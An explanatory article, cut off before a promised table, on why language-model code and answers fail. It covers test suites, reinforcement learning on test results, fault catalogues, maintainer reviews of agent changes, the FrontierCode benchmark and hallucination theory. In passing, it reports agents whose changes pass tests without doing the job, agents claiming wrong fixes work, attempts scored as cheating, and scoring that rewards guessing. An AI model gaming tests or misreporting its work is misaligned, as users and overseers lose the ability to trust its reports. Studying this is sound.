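# Why large language models produce code and answers that fail, and what this shows about their reasoning and self-checking

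## How a language model writes code and answers, and where checking can enter

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large collections of text and code, to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to answer questions and, increasingly, to write software. Much of the output is right, but some is wrong in ways that are hard to see. For example, a program may run without an error message but return the wrong number, or a seven-step argument may read smoothly although step four is false. Why such mistakes happen, and whether the models can find and fix them, depends a good deal on how the models produce output and on whether anything checks it along the way.

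### One token at a time

A model handles text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A small surrounding program then picks one, either the likeliest (greedy decoding) or one at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and calls the model again. The probability of a whole output with tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$ is therefore a product of many small steps:

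$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid \text{prompt}, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer feeds the model existing text and code and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure doesn't run the code, so the model learns from broken programs in public repositories the same way it learns from working ones. It still learns much more than word frequencies, because what comes next in a program usually depends on what the program does, and good predictions have to capture some of that dependence.

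Take a small task, which will serve as the example from here on: return the second-largest distinct number in a list. A familiar way to write it in the language Python is

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

Here `sorted(xs)` puts the list in ascending order and `[-2]` takes the second item from the end. On [1, 2, 3] the function correctly returns 2. On [5, 5, 3] the sorted list is [3, 5, 5], so the function returns 5, but the right answer is 3. Changing the line to `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` fixes the bug because `set(xs)` drops the duplicates before the sort.

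The faulty line and the repaired one first differ after `sorted(`, where the model writes either `xs` or `set`. The word "distinct" in the request raises the probability of `set`, while programs in the training data that used the familiar pattern raise the probability of `xs`. Writing code does not run it, so unless a tool executes the program, the model selects its output using learned probabilities alone.

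Writing out intermediate steps makes up for some of this. A reasoning model is a language model with extra training in writing such working before it answers. Each token of the working joins the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a line noting that [5, 5, 3] sorts to [3, 5, 5] and yields 5 can make `set` far more probable afterwards. The working is itself a prediction of what the program would do, and it can be wrong, but it still helps a lot. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how models do on 43 benchmarks without any written working ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people roughly three minutes. With working and tools, models from the same year finish software tasks that take people many hours. The two sets of tasks differ too much for an exact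 comparison, but the gap is large.

Tools give a model information that working on paper cannot. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple version of this loop. The model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file. The output goes back into its text, and the model acts again until it submits its work or exhausts its budget. If a command runs `second_largest([5, 5, 3])`, the 5 in the output comes from the Python interpreter, and every later token depends partly on the result of actually running the code.

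### What a test can settle

A test suite is a set of inputs and expected outputs used to check a program. If the suite holds only the input [1, 2, 3] with the expected output 2, both the faulty function and the repaired one pass. If it also holds the input [5, 5, 3] with the expected output 3, only the repaired function passes. The second test is a fault-triggering test, a valid test that a faulty program fails and a correct program passes.

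This works only if the test is valid. If somebody overlooks "distinct" in the request and writes 5 as the expected output for [5, 5, 3], the faulty function passes and the repaired one fails. A model that writes both the program and its tests from that same misreading will produce the faulty function and the wrong test, so the function will pass.

Verification means deciding whether a given answer or program is correct. A program that fails one valid test is incorrect. Passing a test suite is much weaker evidence, because the suite covers only a handful of inputs and the program has to work on all of them. Even the repaired function crashes on `[5, 5]`, because only one distinct number is left and the index `[-2]` is out of range. Whether this crash is a fault depends on what the person wanted, which the one-line request doesn't specify.

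Experiments on self-correction are easy to confuse with experiments on external feedback. In self-correction, a model revises its own output using only its own judgement, for instance by rereading `sorted(xs)[-2]` and adding `set` without any new information. External feedback is information the model did not produce itself, such as an error message reading "expected 3, got 5" or a colleague's remark that the list may contain duplicates. Some cases combine the two. A model may choose the input `[5, 5, 3]` and have a tool run the function on it. The result, 5, is external feedback, but the model still judges for itself that 5 is wrong.

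### Rewards, feedback and filters

Test results can serve as rewards during a model's training, as feedback while it works on a task, and as a filter on its finished output.

In reinforcement learning on test results, the model writes several programs for the same task, a machine runs the test suite on each, and training makes the passing programs more probable and the failing ones less probable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, two fields where a computer can check solutions automatically. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. After training, the model writes new programs without these tests. It is again predicting, using parameters that the earlier test results changed.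 The reward also can't separate a correct program from a faulty one that passes the same tests. If [1, 2, 3] is the only test, `sorted(xs)[-2]` gets the same reward as the repaired line, and training makes both more probable.

Feedback during a task changes the model's input text but not its parameters. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested the simplest form of this feedback on seven models. Each model wrote a function and a machine ran the tests. If the function failed, the model received the original problem, its previous attempt and the error message, then tried again, up to five attempts in total. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86.6% on the first attempt and 95.7% after one round of feedback. Three more rounds added less than a percentage point.

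Across the experiment, models repaired about 77% of errors involving undefined names but only about 45% of those in which the code ran and gave a wrong answer, the kind of error in `sorted(xs)[-2]`. The error message for an undefined name more or less identifies the problem, but after a wrong answer the model has to work out the cause. In Arimbur's set-up, the tests that supplied the error messages also decided the final score. If [1, 2, 3] had been the only test, the loop would have stopped at the first attempt and recorded a success, leaving the fault in place.

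A filter acts last, discarding output that fails without changing the model or the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 requests for the second-largest function return the faulty line 70 times, the repaired line 20 times and a program that crashes 10 times. Filtering with [1, 2, 3] removes the crashes and leaves 90 programs, of which 70 are wrong. Filtering with [5, 5, 3] as well leaves only the 20 correct ones. Ten independent attempts would include at least one correct program about 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10}$), and filtering with both tests would keep it. So if the suite includes a test that exposes the fault, a filter can make a system usually right even when its model is usually wrong.

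Real systems combine these. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects. In Epoch AI's version, the agent can run anything in a sealed environment while it works, which gives it feedback. Epoch then grades the finished change by running the project's own unit tests. A software team could use the same tests as a filter by rejecting every change that fails, but it would still need to review the changes that pass. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review changes by agents from 2024 and 2025 that had passed this benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half.

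### What models could do by December 2026

Models can still do hard work. METR rates them by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model has a given chance of completing, usually 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then the method had become imprecise, and METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurement with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent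 models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

Individual achievements give a better sense of what these models can do. In an experiment described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop and has disk and network drivers, windows and an installer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and that a computer has checked the proof.

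Older coding benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows a top score of 97.0% in September 2026, and Vals has stopped running the test on new releases. OpenAI had already stopped using it in February, saying in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had entered training data. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) take it as established that models can write correct code and ask whether a project's maintainer would accept it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that benchmark grades changes with tests the agent has not seen and with a maintainer's list of requirements for behaviour, style and the project's conventions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores on the later version 2.0 of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, 42.8%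 for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Models do worse still on work with no automatic check. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

### Ability, frequency and noticing failure

Readers can easily confuse three questions when they see a score such as 49.1%: whether a model can solve a given task, how often it does so, and whether it can detect its own failures.

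METR found that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate, near one half, doesn't show which tasks the agent can do reliably, sometimes or never. This variation between tasks also limits what a filter can do, because the calculation above assumed independent attempts with the same chance of success. Repeated tries help with the mixed tasks but do very little for those the agent fails every time.

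How often agents succeed depends as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Measured performance also depends on what counts as success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR's long-task estimate for that model was 11.3 hours when attempts METR classed as cheating were scored as failures, and more than 270 hours when they were scored as successes.

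A model's ability and how often it fails don't show whether it can recognise its own failures. Suppose two models each get 90 out of 100 tasks right, but only one flags the ten it got wrong. Its user redoes those ten tasks, while the other model's user, told that all 100 are finished, must either recheck everything or accept ten faults in unknown places. A benchmark that marks only the final output gives both models the same score. The difference matters in practice at OpenAI. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company's agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

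## What goes wrong in generated code: catalogues of faults and reviews by maintainers

To find out what language models get wrong in code, researchers often collect failed programs and sort them by fault. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviews 72 such studies. Many collections hold only a few hundred or a few thousand programs, often in a single language. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) covers a much larger set of 86,726 failed programs, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust.

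### Programs that don't compile, and programs that crash

The models worked on 1,651 contest-style programming problems. Each model wrote five solutions to every problem in each of four languages, without any tools. All four languages use a compiler, which translates source code into a form that can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Of the failed programs, 52,669 didn't compile. The other 34,057 compiled but crashed or raised an error on at least one test.

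Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, because sorting those requires a judgement about what the program should have done. This is a large omission. For example, the faulty `second_largest` returns 5 for [5, 5, 3] without an error message, so it wouldn't appear in this collection.

There were too many programs to sort by hand, so GPT-4.1-mini, one of the seven models, assigned the labels. Two experts labelled 600 programs as a check, and the model's labels matched theirs exactly in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and on whether the program had failed to compile or crashed. GPT-4.1-mini tended to label any invalid memory access as an out-of-bounds error, which probably makes that category too large. The main trends remained after a correction for such mistakes.

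The table gives the commonest errors as a share of all compile errors, or of all runtime errors, in each language.

| Error | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compile errors** | | | | |
| Missing import | 35.5% | 56.6% | 8.1% | 20.5% |
| Mismatched types | 21.9% | 20.3% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 10.4% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 3.8% |
| Ownership or lifetime error | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
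| **Runtime errors** | | | | |
| Out of bounds | 51.1% | 60.0% | 45.5% | 28.1% |
| Out of memory | 32.0% | 10.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Numeric overflow | 4.9% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 44.0% |
| Incorrect input processing | 1.2% | 4.3% | 25.8% | 22.2% |
| Endless recursion | 1.2% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 2.9% |

A missing import means that a program uses something from a library without the line that loads that library. For example, one C++ program by GPT-4.1-mini uses the number type `uint32_t` but never loads `<cstdint>`, which defines it. Mismatched types occur when a program combines types that the language doesn't allow it to mix, such as an ordinary Java number and a `BigInteger`, a type for very large numbers. Ownership errors occur when a program breaks Rust's rules about which part of the program may use a piece of memory.

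Much of the difference between the columns comes from the languages themselves. Java loads its most basic library automatically, so there are fewer imports to omit. This raises the share of type mismatches in the Java total to 43%, even though their number (1,551) is close to that in C (1,497). The models made more type mismatches in Rust (5,616). Nogueira and colleagues suggest that this may be because Rust has a strict type system and appears less in training data.

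Out-of-bounds errors, in which a program tries to read an item at a position that doesn't exist, are the most common runtime errors in every language but Rust. One Java program in the collection fills in a table by reading two places back from position `i`, without checking that `i` is at least 2. When `i` is 1, it tries to read position −1 and crashes. The repaired `second_largest` fails in the same way on [5, 5].

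The number of errors varied widely between models. In C++, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 14B made 2,486 compile errors, while a version of the same size trained specially for code made 970, with much the same mix of faults. Gemini 2.0 Flash made 571, of which 532 were missing imports. Missing imports dominate the C++ column of the table, but GPT-oss 120B, the largest and most recent of the open models, made only one among its 102 compile errors. None of the seven models is among the leading models of late 2026, so the table's percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model forgets an import.

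Boundary mistakes look more persistent. Out-of-bounds errors made up between 39% and 50% of Java runtime errors for each of the seven models, including GPT-oss. Across all languages, their share also grew with difficulty, from about 36% on the easiest problems to 48% on the hardest. Missing imports fell from 39% of compile errors on the easiest problems to 26% on the hardest. Harder problems need longer programs, and the errors are concentrated where the parts of those programs have to agree with each other.

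Nogueira and colleagues also prompted the models to reason step by step before writing code. In C++, the share of missing imports fell from 56.6% to 40.7%, and total compile errors fell too. In Java, runtime errors rose slightly, from 4,051 to 4,090. Planning seems to have helped these models include the parts a program needs, but not predict how the program would behave on an awkward input.

With the plain prompt, a model could retry a failed program up to twice after seeing the result. The missing-import error disappeared in about 80% of cases, but only 12.4% ended with a program that passed every test. Nogueira and colleagues class such errors as fixable, which is true of the missing line itself, but the rest of the program was often wrong too, either because the compile error had hidden other faults or because the revision had introduced new ones. Runtime errors were harder to fix. Most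 persisted through the retries, and fewer than one in ten cases ended with a program that passed every test.

### Faults that stay silent

Numeric overflow accounts for 44% of runtime errors in Rust and about 5% in the other languages. The difference comes from how the languages handle overflow, not from models being bad at arithmetic in Rust.

Computers store most numbers in a fixed amount of space, so the result of raising a number to a high power may not fit. When that happens, Rust stops the program in the debug mode used for these tests, while C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number. Nogueira and colleagues give the example of a Rust program that computes a power without checking for large values. A Java version would raise no error. It might print a wrong answer, in which case this study would have excluded it, or it might pass because the tests never used a large enough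 number.

Input errors follow the same pattern. The usual ways of reading input in C and C++ skip spaces and empty lines, while those in Java and Rust are stricter, so a wrong assumption about the format tends to cause a crash in Java and a wrong answer in C. The figures for C and C++ are low partly because some faults went unnoticed.

Silent faults are also the main reason why working code may not be secure. Suppose a program multiplies two numbers to decide how much memory to reserve. It works with ordinary inputs, so a test suite that checks only those would pass it. But an attacker who supplies very large numbers can make the product overflow to a small value, so that the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it.

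Nogueira and colleagues report that code generated for contest problems often lacks basic input checks and protections against invalid memory use. It is less clear how far this applies to other software, because contest problems normally guarantee the format and range of the input. Human contestants leave out such checks too, and the models may have been following that convention. The same omission is dangerous in a web service, but their collection can't show how often models write contest-style code there.

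### From a fault to its cause

A catalogue like this is good evidence of which faults are common, at least for the models and tasks it covers, but much weaker evidence of why the models made those faults.

Nogueira and colleagues attribute the errors to models constructing programs incompletely, losing consistency as problems get more complex, and reasoning poorly about what happens when the code runs. These are reasonable descriptions of the failed programs, but several different causes could produce the same failed program. For example, the model may have left `set` out of `second_largest` because it followed a familiar pattern from its training data. It may have interpreted "second-largest" as the second item in sorted order, duplicates included. Or it may have represented the request correctly but sampled a wrong token by chance. All three would produce the line `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which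 a catalogue would record as the same fault.

*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (2024), an earlier attempt to find causes, identified 17 types of mistake other than syntax errors and six underlying reasons for them. The researchers proposed a method for verifying the reasons and tested whether GPT-4 could identify them. GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.78, where 1 would mean that it found every instance of each reason and raised no false alarms. This shows that GPT-4 could reproduce the labels fairly well, but it doesn't establish that the labels describe what happened inside the model that wrote the code.

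Flawed training data is a popular and plausible explanation for faults in generated code, since pretraining draws on broken programs as well as working ones. He (2026) points to growing evidence that defects in generated code go back to defects in the training data, and reviewed 114 studies because the specific mechanisms connecting them were still largely unmapped. Sorting finished programs, however many, can't settle whether flawed data causes the faults, because that requires changing the data and seeing whether the faults go away.

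### How agents fail

An agent that can use a compiler will usually find a missing import within seconds, so its failures ought to differ from those of a model without one. *Pairing Matters* (2026) classifies 1,100 failed runs of lightweight coding agents built from various models and harnesses. A harness is the program that runs the model's loop and connects the model to its tools.

The largest group, 386 runs or 35.1%, got stuck in a loop without progress or used up the budget. Another 362, or 32.9%, produced a wrong or incomplete fix. The remaining 352 runs fell into three smaller categories, including breakdowns in communication between the model and its environment. The reviewers checked each run against a list of criteria in a fixed order and gave it the first label that fitted. A run that looped because the agent was looking in the wrong file would therefore get only one label, so the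 shares depend somewhat on the order of the list.

The two largest groups are very different problems for a user. When an agent runs out of budget, the user knows that the work isn't done, but a wrong fix may look finished, and the agent sometimes says that it works.

### Code that passed its tests

The programs discussed so far all failed some check. Someone has to read code that passes to find out what is wrong with it. The most careful attempt to do this is METR's March 2026 study, in which project maintainers reviewed changes written by agents.

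METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by agents running on five models, of which the oldest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests had been too harsh.

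The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged into their code, some of them years earlier. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people and which from agents. As in their normal work, the maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave a reason. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their own projects had merged all 47. This looks alarming at first, but on average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable. Reviewers differ over the last details, and they were judging old issues without the automatic checks that they normally have. METR treated 68% as the best result that anyone could expect from these reviewers and measured the agents against it. If $G$ is the percentage of an agent's changes that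 pass the tests and $M$ the percentage that the maintainers would merge, the adjusted gap is

$$G - \frac{M}{0.68}$$

Averaged over the five models, this gap was 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7), or 34.9 points without the adjustment. The two figures imply that about 57.6% of the agents' changes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 22.7%, or 33.4% after the adjustment.

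The adjustment assumes that the maintainers rejected good changes by agents as often as good changes by people. METR points out that they may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. This may have raised the 68% and made the gap look larger than it is. But METR got a similar result with a more lenient standard, which counted every change that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, so strict reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

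The maintainers gave several kinds of reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes didn't solve the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others solved it but broke something elsewhere in the project. Many had poor code quality, which covers wordy code and code that ignores the project's standards. Only the first two kinds of rejection show that the tests missed a fault. A change rejected for its style may work perfectly, and the tests weren't designed to measure style.

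The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed without doing the job. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was clearly behind the Anthropic models on quality.

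The study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, whereas human contributors normally revise their changes after review, and METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the quality problems. The study also used a single benchmark and a single harness, and stronger models have come out since. METR found that the maintainers' merge rate was rising more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but this result depends on which models are included. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is too imprecise to show whether the gap was growing.

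### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be wrong in the other direction, and the grading method of these benchmarks helps explain how. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark of the same type, describes the method. Its builders search a project's history for a change that fixed a bug or added a feature and take the tests that came with it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the new, which makes them fault-triggering tests in the sense used earlier. An agent's change must make them pass and, to guard against breakages, keep the project's existing tests passing.

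A person wrote the new tests to fit one particular solution, so they can reject other valid ones. Suppose the maintainer who repaired `second_largest` also decided that on [5, 5] it should stop with the message "need two distinct numbers", and wrote a test for exactly those words. Another programmer's version that returns an empty result would fail the test, even though nothing in the request rules this out. Lu and colleagues describe the same problem in existing benchmarks, where tests check for exact error messages, function names that an agent cannot know, or behaviour that the instructions never mention.

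It is unclear how often tests reject valid changes. METR's maintainers looked at 31 changes that the SWE-bench Verified tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one issue. That is 3.7% of the issues, but with such a small sample the true rate could be as high as about 19%. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the same benchmark, however, found that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions.

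This makes the high scores on that benchmark harder to interpret. An agent that passes a test requiring an unmentioned function name has either guessed the name or picked it up somewhere, perhaps from the original solution in its training data. Given the contamination that OpenAI reported, a score of 97% on such tests may reflect some memory of the answers as well as skill. An agent with a lower score may also have solved more issues than its score shows.

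### Grading against a maintainer's standards

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, developed FrontierCode to address both kinds of error. For the first version, released in June 2026, Lu and colleagues worked with more than 20 maintainers, who built 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's guidelines, and has to infer the rest, as a new contributor would.

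The maintainers listed the requirements for each task and separated blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, from lesser points such as readability. Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how much it may add. If the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original faulty code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the fault. A language model grades style and design.

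To avoid rejecting correct solutions, another language model adapts the tests to the agent's work, for instance by changing a function name. Each maintainer also tried to fool the grader, once with a deliberately bad solution that might pass and once with a good but unusual one that might fail. Lu and colleagues, who made the benchmark, report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The grader still relies on language models for some judgements, whereas METR had people read every change.

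One task shows a fault that such a grader can find but ordinary tests can't. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning that the program prints. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line only and sent the rest directly to the error output. The result looks the same on the screen, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made this fault a blocker, so the solution received no credit.

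Whether that counts as a mistake depends on what one expects of a programmer. Nobody running the program today would notice a problem, but the next person to edit it probably would. The task had also asked for the function to handle every warning.

A FrontierCode score isn't simply the percentage of tasks solved. An attempt that misses any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all earns the share of the weighted requirements that it meets. If $b_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ clears every blocker and 0 otherwise, and $q_i$ is the share of the requirements that it meets, the score over $N$ attempts is

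$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,q_i$$

Since $q_i$ can't exceed 1, the score can't be higher than the share of attempts that clear every blocker, and it will usually be lower. A model that clears every blocker in 60% of its attempts, and meets an average of 80% of the requirements in those attempts, scores 48%.

In June the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, raised the difficulty again. It draws on more projects, adds security fixes and performance work, and sets stricter requirements for correctness and design. On average, its model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition tested six models on both versions.

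| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

On version 1.1, all six models were within eight points of each other. On version 2.0, almost 22 points separate the best from the worst, and SWE-2 falls from third place to last. Models that score about the same on smaller changes can evidently differ widely on larger ones. But Cognition changed the size of the tasks, their variety and the grading standards all at once, so the scores don't show which of these was hardest for the weaker models. In Cognition's experience with Devin, models have trouble inferring what a user wants, respecting unstated constraints, and anticipating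 the long-term consequences of a change.

Even so, the best scores are rising quickly. Anthropic reports 32.4% on version 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 49.1% for its successor, Fable 5.2. By the formula above, Fable 5.2 cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts, so the maintainer's rules would have blocked its changes in up to about half of them.

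## What theory says about unavoidable errors and the difficulty of checking

Classifying failed programs can't show whether a better model would have avoided the failures. Several mathematical results address that question for simplified models, and how well they apply to real ones depends on what the simplification leaves out. The best known is about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, such as an invented birthday or an option that a software library doesn't have.

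### From producing text to judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower limit on how often a language model makes errors after pretraining. They show that a model that is bad at judging whether text is valid must also make errors when producing text.

Each text in a finite set of plausible texts is either valid (in $V$) or an error (in $E$). A base model, which has had only pretraining, gives each text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$. Its error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability it gives to the texts in $E$. The training texts come from a distribution $p$ that contains no errors. Real training data do contain errors, so this assumption favours the model.

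In the judging task, half of the texts come from the training distribution and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a judge by accepting a text if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and rejecting it otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of texts that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

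The term $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts as a judge and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model that gave these texts too much or too little probability overall could fit its training data better simply by rescaling their probabilities.

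The proof considers both ways the judge can be wrong. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above $1/|E|$, but its probability in the judging task is only $1/(2|E|)$. The text therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. If the judge instead rejects valid texts that make up, for example, 30% of the training distribution, a calibrated model also puts about 30% of its probability on texts that the judge rejects. Each rejected text has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones together account for at most $|V|/|E|$, and the rest of that probability is on errors.

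The bound can be very tight. Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets $1/365$, below the threshold of $1/364$, so the judge rejects them all, including the correct one. It is wrong on half of the judging task, and $\delta$ is zero because it accepts nothing. The bound is $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is $364/365$, also 99.7%.

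### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help to predict the next. Kalai and colleagues represent such facts as questions whose answers nature picks at random, independently of each other. The training data consist of $N$ examples, each of which either answers a question or replies "I don't know". The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

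$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. For birthdays this is 364. If 20% of a hundred million examples are birthdays that appear only once, the two middle terms subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a calibrated base model should be wrong at least 18% of the time.

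The bound depends on facts that the model has seen, and could have memorised, because they indicate how many facts are missing from the data altogether. Alan Turing devised an estimator for this. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things that occur in it only once, then about 20% of future observations will be of things that don't occur in it at all. A calibrated model answers questions about those missing facts as often as people do in text like its training data, and it can only guess the answers. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that memorises every answer it sees, guesses on the rest, and has an error rate of about $\text{sr}$, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

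These theorems apply only to base models. It is easy to build a system that never hallucinates. It could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums and otherwise reply "I don't know". Its $\delta$ would be large, so the bound permits an error rate of zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

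The singleton bound also explains only some of the errors in code. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the argument, separates arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as the results of arithmetic, which a model could work out from rules. It finds no statistical reason for errors on systematic facts. The name of an obscure library option is arbitrary, and a model may well invent one if the real name appeared at most once in its training data. The result of `sorted(xs)[-2]` when `xs` is `[5, 5, 3]` follows from the rules of Python, so the singleton bound doesn't explain why a model would get it wrong.

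Kalai and colleagues attribute some unavoidable errors to models that represent a task poorly. Their clearest example is the trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models have similar but milder problems. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" rather than as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one. A different way of computing an answer may therefore remove an otherwise unavoidable error.

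### Why guessing pays

If a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, it is natural to ask why models still guess after the further training that follows pretraining. Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $q$ of being right can expect

$$q - (1-q)L$$

which is above zero only if $q > L/(1+L)$. When wrong answers cost nothing, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. When they cost 3 points, the threshold is 75%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, while one with an 80% chance has an expected score of $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$.

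The effect on rankings can be large. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The last three columns show the models' scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

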